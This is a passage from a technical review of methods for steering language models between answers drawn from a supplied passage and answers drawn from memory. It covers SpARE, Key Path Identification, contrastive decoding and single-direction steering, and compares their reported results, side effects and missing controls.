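The other two models responded in much the same way. On Gemma2-9B, memorised answers rose from 26.3% to 44.1% on NQSwap and from 17.1% to 35.5% on MacNoise, while contextual answers rose from 46.0% to 73.8% on NQSwap and from 59.3% to 88.0% on MacNoise. Llama2-7B gained between 13 and 28 percentage points, depending on the dataset and direction. The researchers selected features and settings again for each model, so these results replicate the effect but don't show that the features or settings transfer between models.

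Steering with SpARE also made Llama3-8B less sensitive to the choice of example questions. On NQSwap, it reduced the standard deviation of the share of contextual answers across five sets of examples from 8.4 points to 1.2.

Part of the gain comes from questions where the unsteered model's answer matched neither the memorised nor the contextual answer. Unsteered, Llama3-8B gave one of those two answers to 69.3% of NQSwap questions (26.6% plus 42.7%). Converting every memorised answer would have raised contextual answers to only 69.3%, but SpARE raised them to 77.7%, so at least 8 points came from the remaining questions. The same calculation gives at least 11 points for Gemma2-9B on MacNoise. Some of the unmatched answers may have been the contextual answer in different words, in which case steering changed the wording more than the source.

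Zhao and colleagues also grouped prompts by the model's unsteered answer and scored each group separately, to measure how often steering switched the answer's source. SpARE was better than the contrastive decoding methods (CAD and DoLa) and the other activation edits at changing memorised answers to contextual ones and vice versa. The researchers then steered prompts towards the source the model was already using, where an ideal edit would change nothing. SpARE preserved these answers about as well as in-context examples did. CAD preserved contextual answers best but lost many memorised ones. All of these tests used prompts where the passage conflicts with the model's memory, so they don't show how steering affects ordinary prompts where the two agree.

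### Comparison with other methods

TaskVec, ActAdd and SEA also edit activations. TaskVec replaces the residual stream at one layer with an average activation from prompts that the model answered using the desired source. ActAdd is a version of difference-in-means steering. SEA calculates its edit from desired, undesired and neutral outputs. SpARE beat all three on every model and dataset, although TaskVec came close for contextual answers on MacNoise with Llama2-7B (86.9% against 87.3%). SpARE had the advantage of editing more layers than TaskVec, with four in the Llama models and six in Gemma2-9B.

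CAD, or context-aware decoding, leaves the activations alone and combines two sets of next-token probabilities, one computed with the passage c and the question x, and one with the question only:

log P(y) = (1 + α) log P(y | c, x) − α log P(y | x)

A positive α favours tokens that the passage makes more likely. Zhao and colleagues found that α = 0.6 worked best for steering the Llama models towards context and α = −0.8 for steering them towards memory. With −0.8, the formula becomes 0.2 log P(y | c, x) + 0.8 log P(y | x), so the answer depends mostly on the model's predictions without the passage. CAD runs the model twice for each token, while SpARE runs it once and adds a small calculation at the edited layers.

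DoLa subtracts a multiple of an earlier layer's prediction from the final layer's. It barely changed the results for Llama3-8B. For Gemma2-9B, the researchers found no setting that improved the overall scores, and contextual answers on NQSwap fell from 46.0% to 15.9%.

In Zhao and colleagues' results, averaged over the three models and two datasets, SpARE leads the contrastive decoding method CAD by about 15 points when steering towards context and about 6 when steering towards memory. They nevertheless write that SpARE's advantage over contrastive decoding is especially clear when steering towards memory.

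In-context learning came closest to SpARE on NQSwap, and it needs no access to activations. The prompt contains three examples with false passages, each answered from the desired source. With Gemma2-9B, this produced memorised answers 43.1% of the time, compared with 44.1% for SpARE, a difference smaller than either score's standard deviation. But on MacNoise, examples answered from the passage lowered the share of contextual answers in all three models, from 69.4% to 51.8% in Llama3-8B. This drop accounts for most of SpARE's average lead over in-context learning, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain it.

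### Removing without adding, and adding without removing

Zhao and colleagues ran three reduced versions of SpARE on NQSwap to see which parts of the edit matter:

- Removal alone, which takes out the features of the undesired source, gave zero accuracy for both contextual and memorised answers.
- Addition alone, which puts in the features of the desired source, did worse than no steering.
- An edit that ignores the input uses the full lists z_C and z_M in place of z⁻ and z⁺. It left the results close to those without steering.

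Zhao and colleagues conclude from the first result that SpARE effectively removes the features responsible for the original behaviour. But we would also expect zero accuracy for both answers if removal damaged the activation so badly that the model could no longer answer. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features, with a similar total size, would help distinguish these explanations. The paper does not report such a control.

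The second and third results show more clearly that the parts depend on each other. Removal and addition may partly balance out, keeping the edited activation close to those the model normally produces. The failure of the fixed edit is harder to explain, because ActAdd also adds the same vector to every prompt, yet it raised memorised answers on NQSwap from 26.6% to 37.9% in Llama3-8B. The paper mentions no new search for α in these tests, so a fixed edit might do better at another strength.

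### Which layers to edit

When Zhao and colleagues edited one layer at a time, the middle layers of Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B gave the best results. For the main experiments they edited several layers together: 13 to 16 in Llama3-8B, 12 to 15 in Llama2-7B, and 23 to 25 plus 29 to 31 in Gemma2-9B. The Llama3-8B range includes layer 14, where the conflict probe from their earlier paper peaked. This overlap is convenient for a system that detects a conflict and then steers.

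In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a different way of picking layers. For each layer of Llama3-8B, they trained a small non-linear network to encode activations as sequences of discrete codes, then measured how well the codes separated desired from undesired behaviour. This method selected layers 5, 11 and 12 as well as SpARE's 13 to 16. They extracted the steering vectors with SAEs, as SpARE does.

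On NQSwap, memorised answers rose from 47.5% with SpARE to 49.3%, and contextual answers from 77.7% to 80.2%. On MacNoise, the gains were 1.9 and 0.6 points, respectively. These differences are small next to standard deviations of up to 1.6 points, and the figures for SpARE and the other baselines are identical to those Zhao and colleagues published. Better layer selection may help a little, but memorised answers stayed below 50%.

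### What the conflict probe reads after steering

Zhao and colleagues edited Llama3-8B at layer 15 and then applied the conflict probe to the later layers. The probe's AUROC fell immediately when they steered towards memory and rose when they steered towards context, which they describe as the conflict signal fading and growing, respectively.

Put more simply, the edit moves activations along the direction the probe measures. It changes activations only for the conflict prompts, not for the prompts with supporting passages. If steering towards memory lowers the conflict prompts' scores, the two groups overlap more and the AUROC drops. If steering towards context raises them, the groups move apart. In both cases, the false passage is still in the prompt and the original answer is still in the model's weights.

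The two groups may also overlap because the model gives the memorised answer when the passage supports it, and often gives the same answer when a conflict prompt is steered to memory. The probe could therefore be picking up signs of the coming answer as well as signs of conflict. A practical system would be safest reading the probe on an unedited run or at a layer before the first edit. In SpARE's main setup for Llama3-8B, the first edit is at layer 13, just before the layer where the probe works best.

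Steering also changed how concentrated the activation was in a few dimensions, as measured by kurtosis. After steering towards context at layer 15, kurtosis was much higher from layer 19 onwards, and after steering towards memory it was lower. Kurtosis is also higher for contextual answers than for memorised ones without steering, so the edited activations resemble natural ones in at least this respect.

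*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) suggests that activations can become more concentrated for reasons other than the model's choice between context and memory. It found that last-layer activations were also more concentrated on conflict prompts than on prompts with truthful passages (the Hoyer measure was about 0.04 higher), and that longer contexts increased concentration too. The paper interprets this as a response to unfamiliar or difficult input. A rise in kurtosis is therefore only weak evidence that the model has switched to using its context.

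### Why steering to memory is harder

Every method that Zhao and colleagues tested was better at turning memorised answers into contextual ones than the reverse. In Llama3-8B, SpARE added 35 points to contextual answers on NQSwap and 21 to memorised ones. On MacNoise the gains were 23 and 12. The researchers attribute this difference to language models' general tendency to follow context, and cite ConflictBank, where most models answered from memory in fewer than 10% of cases.

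Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found a similar asymmetry with a different method. They placed a false answer in sentences that stated it as a fact about the subject and in sentences unrelated to the subject. They then subtracted the average activations for the first kind of sentence from those for the second to get a steering vector. They added this vector at different layers and tokens in three models with one or two billion parameters, using questions that each model could answer both from memory and from context.

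Steering towards context worked with α = −3 at all three positions tested and hardly affected fluency. Steering towards memory required α = +30 and made the output noticeably less fluent. It also worked only when applied at the false answer in the passage, where it reduced the model's attention to that answer. When applied at the last token, it made the model copy the false answer less often but did not make it produce the memorised one instead. Farahani and colleagues conclude that the last token is too late because the model is already relying on the context by then.

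A likely reason is that steering towards memory requires more than suppressing the context. At the end of the Lyon prompt, attention has already brought in information about "Lyon", but suppressing it helps only if the model has also retrieved "Paris" from its weights. Steering towards context is easier because the passage is still in the prompt and later attention layers can read it again.

SpARE raises the share of memorised answers from the final position, so that position cannot be too late for every model and prompt. The experiments differ in several ways. Farahani and colleagues told their models to copy from the context where possible, and their authoritative false sentences reduced the share of memorised answers to almost zero before steering. In the SpARE experiments, Llama3-8B already gave memorised answers to more than a quarter of the NQSwap questions, which suggests that the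 memorised answer was often still available.

Although steering towards memory has been called harder, it is not less successful in every experiment. In the same tests by Farahani and colleagues, steering Gemma2-2B towards memory on PopQA questions produced the memorised answer in up to 66% of cases, while steering towards context succeeded in up to 34%, though the two tests used different prompts. Zhao and colleagues also did not need a higher α for memory, and they used a lower one for Gemma2-9B, although α multiplies a different edit in each direction.

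SpARE's lower score could be partly because Llama3-8B cannot answer some of the test questions without a passage. Steering the model towards memory will not produce the right answer to those questions. Zhao and colleagues describe a closed-book test for the questions in their development set, from which they drew the examples, but not for the test questions, so it is unclear how close 47.5% is to the best possible score.

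The missing comparison is easy to run by deleting the passage, asking each test question again, and counting how often the model gives the original answer. CAD with α = −1 is exactly this test, because the term with the passage disappears. With α = −0.8, CAD produced only 33.7% memorised answers on NQSwap, which may mean that many of the answers were not in memory. Deleting the passage would also get an answer from memory with less computation whenever the system can identify the false passage and needs nothing else from it.

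### Limits that the authors state

SpARE needs an SAE for each layer it edits. Public ones existed for Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, but Zhao and colleagues had to train their own for Llama2-7B, using 10 billion tokens of text and about 300 hours on an A100 graphics processor per layer, or about 1,200 hours for four layers. They tried no other layers in that model because training takes so much compute. They point out that an SAE is a general tool which others can reuse, so the training time need not be attributed to SpARE alone.

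The experiments cover short factual questions with a single false passage. Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work for complex reasoning, questions that combine several facts, or long answers. Long answers are particularly difficult because the edit applies only to the last token of the prompt, and an essay may need to draw on different sources in different sentences.

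Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that a choice between context and memory may be too crude. The Hinton passage is wrong about the song but correct about his 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Steering the model toward the passage repeats the error about the song, while steering it toward memory leaves out the prize if the model's training ended before the award. They suggest that a separate model could act as a critic that assesses which source to trust.

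## Key Path Identification: steering with a few linked features instead of many

SpARE selects about 400 features in Gemma2-9B. Zhang and colleagues argue that most features chosen this way are redundant and weaken the steering. Their method, Key Path Identification (KPI), steers the same model towards context, but not towards memory, with eight features on MacNoise and eleven on NQSwap.

Ranking features by correlation causes the redundancy. Suppose one feature makes the model take its answer from the passage and also activates two later features that have no effect on the answer. All three are active when the model answers from the passage, so all three get a high score.

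### Single features against the whole set

Zhang and colleagues measured each feature's contribution by steering Gemma2-9B with one context feature at a time and counting how many answers to 200 development prompts switched from memory to the passage. In layers 30 and 31, most features switched few answers, but some switched more than SpARE's whole set did. The most effective feature in layer 30 ranked fairly low by mutual information, so a cut-off that includes it also includes many weaker features.

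The comparison makes the single features look somewhat better than they are. Zhang and colleagues steered each one at twice its largest recorded activation, whereas the amount of steering in SpARE depends on average activations. A feature picked as the best of many on 200 prompts will also tend to do slightly worse on new prompts.

Another experiment found that rankings miss good combinations. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* took the top 100 features from SpARE and three similar methods in Gemma2-2B, and replaced the lower half with features drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Over 32 draws, some of the mixed sets steered better than the original 100.

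### From candidates to a key path

KPI starts from SpARE's mutual-information ranking and then tests what the features do. In Gemma2-9B it works as follows:

1. Take the ten highest-ranked context features in each layer from 18 to 36, which gives 190 candidates.
2. Steer each candidate alone on ten prompts. In its own layer and every later one, record the five features whose activation rises most.
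3. Draw a link from the steered candidate to each recorded feature that is also a candidate.
4. Rank the candidates by their number of incoming links.
5. Steer each top-ranked candidate alone on 200 prompts. The layer of the one that switches the most answers becomes the key layer.
6. Steer the top-ranked features in the key layer and the layers before it together. These form the key path.

The rise in step 2 is an average over the prompts x, where aᵥ(x) is the normal activation of feature v and aᵥ⁽ᵘ⁾(x) is its activation when feature u is steered:

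Δ(u→v) = mean over x of [aᵥ⁽ᵘ⁾(x) − aᵥ(x)]

Zhang and colleagues reason that the effects of other features converge at a feature with many incoming links. They leave out the layers after the key layer because the edit already influences them. Building the graph took 3.9 hours on one A100 GPU.

The number of incoming links is an imperfect measure of a feature's importance. A candidate in layer 36 can receive links from all 190 candidates, but one in layer 18 can receive them only from the ten in its own layer. Zhang and colleagues recognise this advantage for later layers and rely on step 5 to correct it. They also attribute redundancy to strong features activating weak ones, so weak features can have many incoming links too. Only step 5 tests whether a feature changes the answer. A simpler method would skip the graph and choose the features that give the best results when steered alone, but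 the paper does not compare the two.

The final edit multiplies each selected feature's vector by its own α and adds the results at the last prompt position. Each α is the feature's largest recorded activation multiplied by a common coefficient, which is 0.9 for Gemma2-9B. One feature in layer 28 has a largest activation of about 60, so its α is about 54.

KPI therefore adds the same vector on every prompt and removes nothing. Steering failed when Zhao and colleagues changed SpARE to only add features, or to ignore the prompt's own feature values. KPI does both and still works, so those failures probably came from the particular features or steering strengths SpARE used.

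### Results on answers that came from memory

For each model and dataset, Zhang and colleagues tested 200 prompts on which the unsteered model had given the memorised answer despite a false passage. Another model, Qwen3-14B, judged whether each steered answer matched the passage, and the table gives the percentage that did. STA, another SAE method, selects features whose activations differ between the two groups in both size and frequency.

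| Method | NQSwap, Llama3-8B | NQSwap, Llama-3.1-8B | NQSwap, Gemma2-9B | MacNoise, Llama3-8B | MacNoise, Llama-3.1-8B | MacNoise, Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| In-context examples | 22.8 | 16.0 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| CAD | 8.2 | 14.7 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| STA | 61.2 | 24.0 | 31.7 | 47.2 | 38.3 | 14.8 |
| SpARE | 68.8 | 48.8 | 69.5 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 43.0 |
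| KPI | 72.8 | 50.7 | 79.3 | 63.8 | 58.5 | 75.8 |

The scores start near zero because of how the researchers chose the prompts, so they cannot be compared with SpARE's original results, which cover all the test questions, including those the model already answered from context. There, Llama3-8B gave memorised answers to 26.6% of the NQSwap questions. Switching 72.8% of those answers to contextual ones would raise the overall share of contextual answers by only about 19 percentage points.

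The selection may also explain why in-context examples do so badly here. They trail SpARE by 46 points, but came within 5 points of it when Zhao and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on NQSwap. Examples may mostly help with answers that match neither source, which this test excludes.

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18% over the best SAE baseline. KPI averages 66.8% and SpARE 56.7%, a difference of about 10 percentage points. More than half of the total gain comes from Gemma2-9B on MacNoise. Without that result, the difference is under 6 points, and for Llama-3.1-8B it is 2 to 4 points, with standard deviations of up to 5.

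The researchers attribute SpARE's low score in that case to its choice of layers. SpARE skips layers 26 to 28 of Gemma2-9B, which contain five of KPI's eight MacNoise features. The largest gain may therefore come from editing better layers rather than fewer features. Running SpARE's selection on layers 24 to 28 would separate the two explanations.

### What the selected features do

The feature lists for NQSwap and MacNoise overlap considerably, although Zhang and colleagues selected them from different training examples. In Gemma2-9B, six of the eight MacNoise features are also among the eleven for NQSwap. The overlap is six of the ten MacNoise features in Llama3-8B and three of ten in Llama-3.1-8B. Some features therefore seem to influence source choice on both kinds of passage.

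Steering with a feature in layer 28 of Gemma2-9B made most heads in the next key layer attend more to the answer in the passage. Steering with a feature in layer 24 had mixed effects on attention in the layer right after it but increased attention to the answer later in the model. This fits the earlier explanation that steering towards context is easier because later layers can attend to the passage again.

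Zhang and colleagues also added the layer-28 feature's vector at earlier layers, and it worked about as well there. Features with similar vectors in neighbouring layers also steered well. The eight features may therefore partly repeat one direction, although all eight together did better than any one alone.

### Side effects and the FaithEval test

To check for side effects, Zhang and colleagues steered prompts without a conflict, which the models almost always answered correctly when unsteered. KPI lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points and SpARE by 4 to 23. In the earlier example, where a probe raises 95 false alarms per 1,000 prompts, KPI would make about 1 to 5 of those 95 answers wrong and SpARE about 4 to 22.

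Steering also lowered scores on other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Gemma2-9B solved 62.6% without steering, 61 to 62% with KPI and 53 to 55% with SpARE. Llama3-8B's score fell from 38.2% to as low as 33.0% with KPI. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed when the edit applied only to the last prompt token. When it applied to every token, scores stayed between 60 and 67% with KPI but fell to between 23 and 30% with SpARE, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

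Zhang and colleagues then tested transfer on the counterfactual part of FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each passage in this part was written to support a false answer, and a model scores by giving that answer. Zhang and colleagues kept the features and steering strengths from NQSwap or MacNoise and used every question, including those the models already answered from the passage.

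| | Llama3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| SpARE, settings from NQSwap | 22.4 | 13.1 | 50.6 |
| SpARE, settings from MacNoise | 20.0 | 11.1 | 60.4 |
| KPI, settings from NQSwap | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.5 |
| KPI, settings from MacNoise | 61.2 | 60.2 | 61.4 |

KPI improved every score by 6 to 13 points, while SpARE greatly lowered the scores of both Llama models. But KPI's effect was much weaker than on the original datasets, NQSwap and MacNoise, where it switched 51 to 79% of the answers. Here, its net gain equals 13 to 25% of the answers the unsteered models got wrong.

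### Dependence on the quality of the SAE

Llama-3.1-8B is the only one of the three models for which all the SAE methods did worse on NQSwap than on MacNoise. Its single features showed the same drop. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that steering depends on the quality of the SAE. However, they used only one set of SAEs for this model, so the drop may instead come from how the model itself responds to the two datasets. Testing another set of SAEs on the same model would help separate these explanations, as would testing a difference-in-means direction, which needs no SAE. If that direction showed the same drop, the SAE would be a less likely cause.

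KPI also needs SAEs for many consecutive layers, which Zhang and colleagues could not find for models with 70 billion parameters or more. At the rate Zhao and colleagues reported for Llama2-7B, training SAEs for ten layers would take 3,000 hours on an A100.

### Do SAE features steer better than plain directions?

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether SAE features are worth this effort. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making Gemma models write about a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It took 500 concepts per layer from published descriptions of SAE features. The SAE method steered with the feature matching each concept, and difference-in-means used a direction computed from 144 generated examples per concept. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the overall score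 is the harmonic mean of the three. SAE features averaged 0.165, difference-in-means 0.239 and a prompt asking for the concept 0.894.

The benchmark also shows that detection accuracy can be a poor predictor of steering performance. Linear probes detected concepts with an average AUROC of 0.940, but steering along the probe's direction scored only 0.098. When Wu and colleagues chose SAE features by how well they detected the concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering became slightly worse.

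Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the choice of features. They distinguish features that respond to patterns in the input from features that change the output, and found that few do both. To find the second kind, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's vector favours most under the logit lens. They then amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the highest-ranked of these tokens becomes more probable. With p as that token's probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the increase in

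(1 − r/V) × p

They repeated the AxBench test on Gemma2-9B, keeping only features with a high output score. Their table sets the results beside the original ones:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
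| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but part of it appeared before filtering. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge raised the unfiltered scores. In their own runs, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It also drops the concepts whose features fail the test, while the difference-in-means scores cover all 500 concepts. The comparison therefore shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that SAEs beat plain directions on the same concepts.

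In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead changed the feature descriptions, relabelling features by matching their activations to the tags that users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score on several sites but still scored below prompting. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in products.

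These tests ask a model to write about a fixed topic, but source choice has none. A feature that makes the model follow the passage should favour "Lyon" on one prompt and another city on the next. Arad and colleagues' output score could easily reject such a feature, because their neutral prompt contains no passage to follow. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found a related pattern in Gemma2-2B. When they removed the same feature in different contexts, the changes in the model's output scores rarely shared one direction. The changes were especially scattered for features involved in copying or in applying rules from the prompt. KPI's test suits source choice better because it counts switched answers, whatever the answer is.

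*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* compares difference-in-means steering with SAE methods on NQSwap. It also improves the SAE methods by adding neighbours, which are features whose vectors resemble those of the top-ranked features. On Llama2-7B, difference-in-means steering produced the intended contextual answer 63.6% of the time, compared with 68.5 to 70.0% for the SAE methods and 68.6 to 71.3% when neighbours were added. On Gemma2-2B, difference-in-means reached 60.3%, slightly more than any SAE method with or without neighbours. The standard deviations are about 1 to 4 points, so SAE features have at best a modest advantage on one of the two models.

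Zhang and colleagues report no plain-direction baseline for KPI. The question of whether an SAE improves on a plain direction is narrower here than in the general dispute, because KPI's edit at each layer is a single fixed vector that the SAE only helps to find. A fair test would compute the difference in means at the same layers, tune its strength on the same 200 development prompts, and compare the two methods on switched answers and on damage to prompts without a conflict.

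## Single directions that raise or lower the use of context

Two studies, without using an SAE, reduce the model's choice between context and stored knowledge to a single direction in the residual stream. Each study derives its direction from a different kind of contrasting prompt pair, so the two directions may not capture the same thing.

### A task that tells the model which source to use

Most conflict prompts don't include an instruction about whether to believe the passage, so researchers have to sort them afterwards by the model's answer. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) instead adds an instruction to each prompt, such as "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context". With the passage about Lyon, the correct answer is "Paris" under the first instruction and "Lyon" under the second. Because the passage and question stay the same,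 any difference in the model's activations between the two prompts comes from the instruction.

They scored models by pair accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model gives the right answer under both instructions. A model that always follows the passage therefore scores 0%, not 50%.

Their main dataset, BaseFakepedia, contains paragraphs that a language model wrote to support false answers to questions about 23 kinds of facts. They fine-tuned the attention weights of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B on 2,048 examples of the task. The fine-tuned models solved 85 to 95% of the pairs.

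### Finding the layers

To find where the instruction takes effect, Minder and colleagues interchanged attention outputs at the final prompt position between the two prompts of a pair. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and so 2³² possible sets of layers to interchange, far too many to test. They searched in three steps:

1. Starting from the first layer, interchange more and more layers until the other prompt's answer becomes highly probable at some point in the network. A decoding method similar in purpose to the logit lens reads the answer at each layer.
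2. Remove layers from the start of this range for as long as the answer stays highly probable.
3. If a later layer suppresses the answer, interchange that layer too, and continue until the answer wins at the output.

In the fine-tuned Llama model, swapping activations at layers 12 to 16 between "listen" and "ignore" prompts was enough to switch the answer in both directions. These layers probably carry the instruction rather than the answer, because when the researchers moved the "listen" instruction into an "ignore" prompt this way, the contextual answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. Later layers probably use the instruction to select one answer or the other. SpARE edits nearly the same range, layers 13 to 16, in the closely related Llama3-8B.

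In further interchanges, the memorised answer entered mainly through layers 13 to 18, while layers from 24 onwards were enough to transfer the contextual answer. Neither answer could be transferred without layer 24.

Memorised answers also seem to reach the final position through attention. Replacing the attention outputs of seven layers with those from a different question gave that question's memorised answer a probability of 86% at layer 27. Replacing all the MLP outputs at the final position gave that answer a probability of at most 54%. This fits the view that MLPs retrieve a fact at an earlier position, such as the word "France", and attention then carries it to the end of the prompt.

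### Finding the direction and setting its value

Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction u, a vector of length 1, in the residual stream after layer 16. The product u·h is the activation's value along that direction. Their edit changes this value to c and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h + (c − u·h)u

During training, c is the value that the other prompt of the pair has along u, so the edit is an interchange of one coordinate. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts u to minimise the average of

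−log P(the other prompt's answer | this prompt with the edit)

This method selects u for its effect on the answer, unlike probe training or difference-in-means steering. It therefore avoids the problem that a direction that works well for detection may steer poorly.

After training, a constant c replaces the component along u that came from the other prompt, and the prompt no longer needs an instruction. In Llama-3.1, c = 6 steers towards context and c = −6 towards memory. Suppose u = (1, 0) and two prompts have the activations (4, 3) and (9, 3). Setting c to −6 turns both into (−6, 3). Adding a fixed vector (−10, 0) would instead give (−6, 3) and (−1, 3), so the second prompt would still be further towards context than the first.

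The researchers chose the constants on a validation set, and the values vary widely between models. They used −5 for context and 5 for memory in Mistral, and 150 for context and −100 for memory in Gemma (the sign of u is arbitrary).

### Results in other models and on other tasks

Setting the value along the direction u gave the fine-tuned Llama model a pair accuracy of 83% without any instruction in the prompt. The same model scored 95% with written instructions and no steering.

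Minder and colleagues also applied the same direction to Llama models that they had not fine-tuned. The ordinary instruct model reached 73%, well above its score with written instructions. The base model, which has no training in following instructions, scored 0% when given only the passage and question. With ten worked examples in the prompt, it did better than the steered fine-tuned model. The direction had little effect on a base model that they fine-tuned separately, perhaps because its weights differed most from those of the model in which they found u.

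This transfer is within one model family. For Gemma and Mistral, the researchers fitted a new direction on each fine-tuned model, and that direction also worked on the corresponding instruct and base models. The result replicates across families, but no direction transferred from one family to another.

A pair accuracy of 73% also means that steering towards memory produced the memorised answer on at least 73% of the questions. SpARE reached 47.5% on NQSwap with Llama3-8B. The datasets and prompts differ too much to rank the methods, but both methods edit the final prompt position. The 73% result is further evidence that editing there is not always too late to steer the model towards memory.

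The Llama direction also worked on two other datasets, where it matched or beat written instructions. One dataset requires an extra step of reasoning. For example, the prompt states that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, then asks which country Tunis is in. The other redefines numbers. If the context says that 5 = 9, the contextual answer to (5 + 1)/2 is 5 instead of 3.

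Steering towards context generally worked better when the context gave the final answer, such as (5 + 1)/2 = 7, than when it changed only an intermediate step, such as 5 + 1 = 8. The direction may therefore control copying from the context more than reasoning with it.

Minder and colleagues also argue that models use this direction even when their activations are not edited. They compared versions of Llama-3.1 and measured how much the average value along u differed between the two instructions. This difference correlated with pair accuracy at 0.908 in Llama-3.1 and above 0.87 in Gemma and Mistral. But a model that ignores the instruction should show little difference along many directions, so the correlation doesn't show that models use u in particular. Experiments on source authority test this more directly.

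### The arbitration vector

Farahani and colleagues call the steering vector described earlier an arbitration vector. The prompts used to build it share an instruction but contain different passages. In one example, the question is which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, and the true answer is Antarctica. The relevant passage gives a false answer, stating that Elkhorn Ridge is located in the continent of Dublin, while the irrelevant passage is about gardening in Dublin. Models tend to copy the answer from a relevant passage and to answer from memory when the passage is irrelevant.

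The dataset has 7,642 examples covering 27 relations, such as birthplace, employer and continent. The researchers sampled both popular and obscure subjects, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. Some false answers are of the right type, such as another continent when the true answer is a continent, and others are not, such as a city. GPT-5-mini wrote the passages, with a limit of 12 to 16 words for both kinds so that length would not distinguish them.

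The vector points from relevant passages to irrelevant ones, so a positive α pushes the model towards memory. This sign convention is the reverse of the one in the earlier formula for difference-in-means steering. Averaging over 27 relations should remove most of what is specific to any one relation, such as a link to geography.

They computed a separate vector for each layer at three positions (the subject's name, the false answer and the last token) and added each vector at the position it came from. In Gemma2-2B, steering towards memory worked best in early layers, at about layer 6, and steering towards context worked best around layer 12. A steering strength (α) of 1 in either direction was too weak, and an α of 100 destroyed the output's fluency.

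The table gives the best exact-match scores (%) across all layers for edits at the false answer, with α = 30 for memory and α = −3 for context. Each cell gives the PopQA score first, then the EntityQuestions score. Both datasets contain short factual questions.

| Model | Memory, question first | Context, question first | Memory, passage first | Context, passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66 / 53 | 34 / 38 | 54 / 43 | 3 / 3 |
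| T5Gemma-2B | 74 / 74 | 46 / 39 | 70 / 68 | 21 / 31 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 25 / 36 | 15 / 17 | 52 / 54 | 8 / 10 |

Steering towards memory had the higher peak in all twelve comparisons, even though the paper's title says that copying is easier to induce than recall. "Easier" here means that copying needs a smaller α, can be induced at more positions and reduces fluency less.

The memory direction was also tested on prompts containing an authoritative false statement, while the context direction was tested on prompts containing a vague sentence such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry", which does not answer the question. The context test counted as a success if the model answered "Dublin" anyway. A low score on it does not show that the vector would fail to make a model accept a relevant passage, which is what KPI's test measures.

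Placing the passage before the question reduced context steering in every model and nearly eliminated it in Gemma2-2B. With this order, a decoder-only model such as Gemma2-2B processes the false answer before the question, so an edit at the false answer cannot use information about the question. This can only be part of the explanation, because OLMo-2 has the same limitation and kept about half of its score.

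Farahani and colleagues suggest that OLMo-2's results may be weaker because it is the smallest model. However, its results are clearly weaker in both directions only when the question comes before the passage. When the passage comes first, steering towards memory works about as well on OLMo-2 as on Gemma2-2B for PopQA, and better for EntityQuestions.

### What a direction means depends on the contrast

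Both vectors shift answers between context and memory. The vector from Minder and colleagues comes from comparing prompts that tell the model to use the passage with prompts that tell it not to, while the arbitration vector comes from comparing passages that address the question with passages that do not. The gardening sentence, which does not address the question, does not contradict the model's memory either, so the second group of passages contains no knowledge conflict.

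This may explain why the arbitration vector steers towards memory only when it is added at the false answer. Adding it there makes "Dublin" look more like a word from an unrelated sentence, so later positions attend to it less. An edit at the last token comes too late to reduce that attention.

Part of the arbitration vector may encode repetition of the subject's name rather than relevance, because the relevant passages repeat the name and the irrelevant ones never mention it. A useful control would be a sentence that mentions both names without answering the question, such as "A hiker from Dublin photographed Elkhorn Ridge".

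The direction from Minder and colleagues could be part of a general mechanism for following instructions, and they leave open whether it affects other kinds of instruction-following. It also steers the model's answers to prompts that don't say which source to use, so it does more than record the instruction's wording. Later work uses it as a baseline for steering on other datasets.

Other contrasts produce directions with other meanings. The earlier difference-in-means formula sorts conflict prompts by the model's answer, so the two groups contain different questions, and the vector may partly encode how familiar the model is with their subjects. *Hidden Commitment* describes a direction whose sign tracks which of two contradictory documents a small Qwen model uses in its answer. Both documents are in the prompt, so this direction distinguishes between parts of the context rather than between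 context and memory.

One could test whether the instruction and relevance directions are the same by combining the two contrasts in one model:

| | Relevant false passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| "Only listen to the context" | Instruction favours context, and so does relevance | Instruction favours context, relevance favours memory |
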